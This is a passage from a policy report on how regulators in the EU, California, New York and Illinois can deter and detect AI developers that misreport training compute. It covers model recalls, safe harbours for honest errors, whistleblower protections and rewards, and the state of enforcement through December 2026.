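A company shut out of a market earns no profit there, whereas a fine takes only some of its profit. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a further fine. If a quarter of the example model's revenue came from Europe, a six-month withdrawal would cost the company about $300 million in profit, more than it gained by releasing a month early.

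*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of using this power to recall models in "extreme cases". He did so on September 11, 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A false compute figure alone would probably not justify a permanent recall, which would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. Suspending the model until the provider completes the tests it skipped would be easier to defend, and would cancel the head start the provider gained from the false figure.

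The European Commission can act before it opens a formal case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the evidence points to an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

### Safe harbours for honest errors

If a developer finds an honest mistake in its reported compute figure and would face the full penalty for correcting it, the developer does better by staying silent, because the regulator may never find the mistake. A safe harbour changes this incentive by waiving or sharply reducing the penalty when the developer corrects the mistake promptly.

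Existing laws only partly protect companies that make reasonable estimates or correct their reports early. The Commission's margin allows for reasonable estimates, and Article 101 requires it to consider the gravity and duration of an infringement, so an early correction should lower the fine. But neither guarantees a particular result. In New York and Illinois, the daily penalties stop growing when a company corrects its statement, but $1,000 a day is too little to make a large company hurry.

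A poorly designed safe harbour would invite abuse. The company in the example could report a false figure, release its model a month early, correct the figure and keep the $200 million. A drafter could prevent this with four conditions:

- The developer recorded its method and assumptions before it calculated the figure.
- It corrected the figure within, say, 30 days of discovering the error.
- It did so before the regulator asked about that model.
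- It carried out the overdue duties, and suspended any wider release until it had finished.

American tax law uses a similar cutoff. Taxpayers can usually avoid the penalty for inaccuracy if they file a corrected return before the tax authority contacts them about an audit, unless the original return was fraudulent.

### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

Employees who are willing to speak up can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspectors can. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain managers. AGORA's copy of the law defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs or an accountant who pays for the chips probably knows more about the compute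 count than these employees do, but may not be covered.

Critics consider this too narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments made fewer people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) adds that employees who sue can obtain only injunctions and attorneys' fees. The section also binds only frontier developers, so an employee who reasonably but wrongly believes that a model exceeded 10^26 operations might find that the employer was never covered.

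"Illusion" is an overstatement, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place. That law protects any employee, including the engineer and the accountant, who reports a reasonably suspected breach of state or federal law to the government. For the safety staff it covers, SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates.

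Illinois went further by amending its general Whistleblower Act, which now forbids any employer from retaliating against an employee for reporting a violation of the AI law in good faith. As worded, the act could protect someone at a cloud company who reports a customer. New York's final law has no whistleblower section, as MultiState notes, so employees there must rely on the state's general protections.

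The Chinese-language news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three ways to report to the EU's AI Office: a complaint form for anyone, a channel for companies that build on a model, and a confidential tool for people who work with AI providers. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects contractors, and people who are mistaken but had reasonable grounds. It works through EU countries' national laws, so it does little for an engineer in San Francisco. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints under Articles 53 to 55, which cover the documentation and systemic-risk duties but not the duty to notify in Article 52.

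None of the four laws offers rewards to informants. Rahman recommended rewards as a defence against training hidden across many sites, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If rewards raised the chance of a penalty from 10% to 40%, the expected cost of a 1% fine in the example would rise from $50 million to $200 million, the same increase as quadrupling the fine. At the same percentages, a reward from SB 53's maximum fine would be at most $300,000, which may not persuade an engineer to risk a career and a large shareholding. Paying only after a successful case would limit false accusations.

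### Enforcement up to December 2026

No regulator appears to have penalised a developer over a compute figure by early December 2026. At that point the European Union had been able to impose fines for only four months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that developers' figures are accurate.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills reports that it sent requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies on September 1. The two accounts may describe separate batches or give different dates for the same one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission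 can fine a provider for a false answer to a formal request, so even routine questions about compute would raise the cost of misreporting.

The Commission has broad powers to inspect models. The implementing regulation lets it appoint outside experts and demand access to a model's parameters and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also order the provider to switch off logging that would track the inspection. But these powers are for evaluating models, and the Commission would still need training records to check how many operations training used. The Commission can reopen a closed case if its decision relied on misleading information.

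Limitation periods could let a developer escape a penalty if its false compute figure stays hidden long enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes that the regulation, in force since August 10, sets such periods. Drafters in other jurisdictions could have the period start only when the regulator learns of the false figure, or reasonably could have.

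Staffing may limit the Commission more than its legal powers do. The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office employed more than 125 people, but they also work on research funding and support for European companies. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to 高.

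The states will fund enforcement differently. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, and both New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. California's SB 53 imposes no such charge and gives the Attorney General no new power to demand training records, so an investigation there would depend on the Attorney General's general subpoena powers and whatever staff the office could spare.
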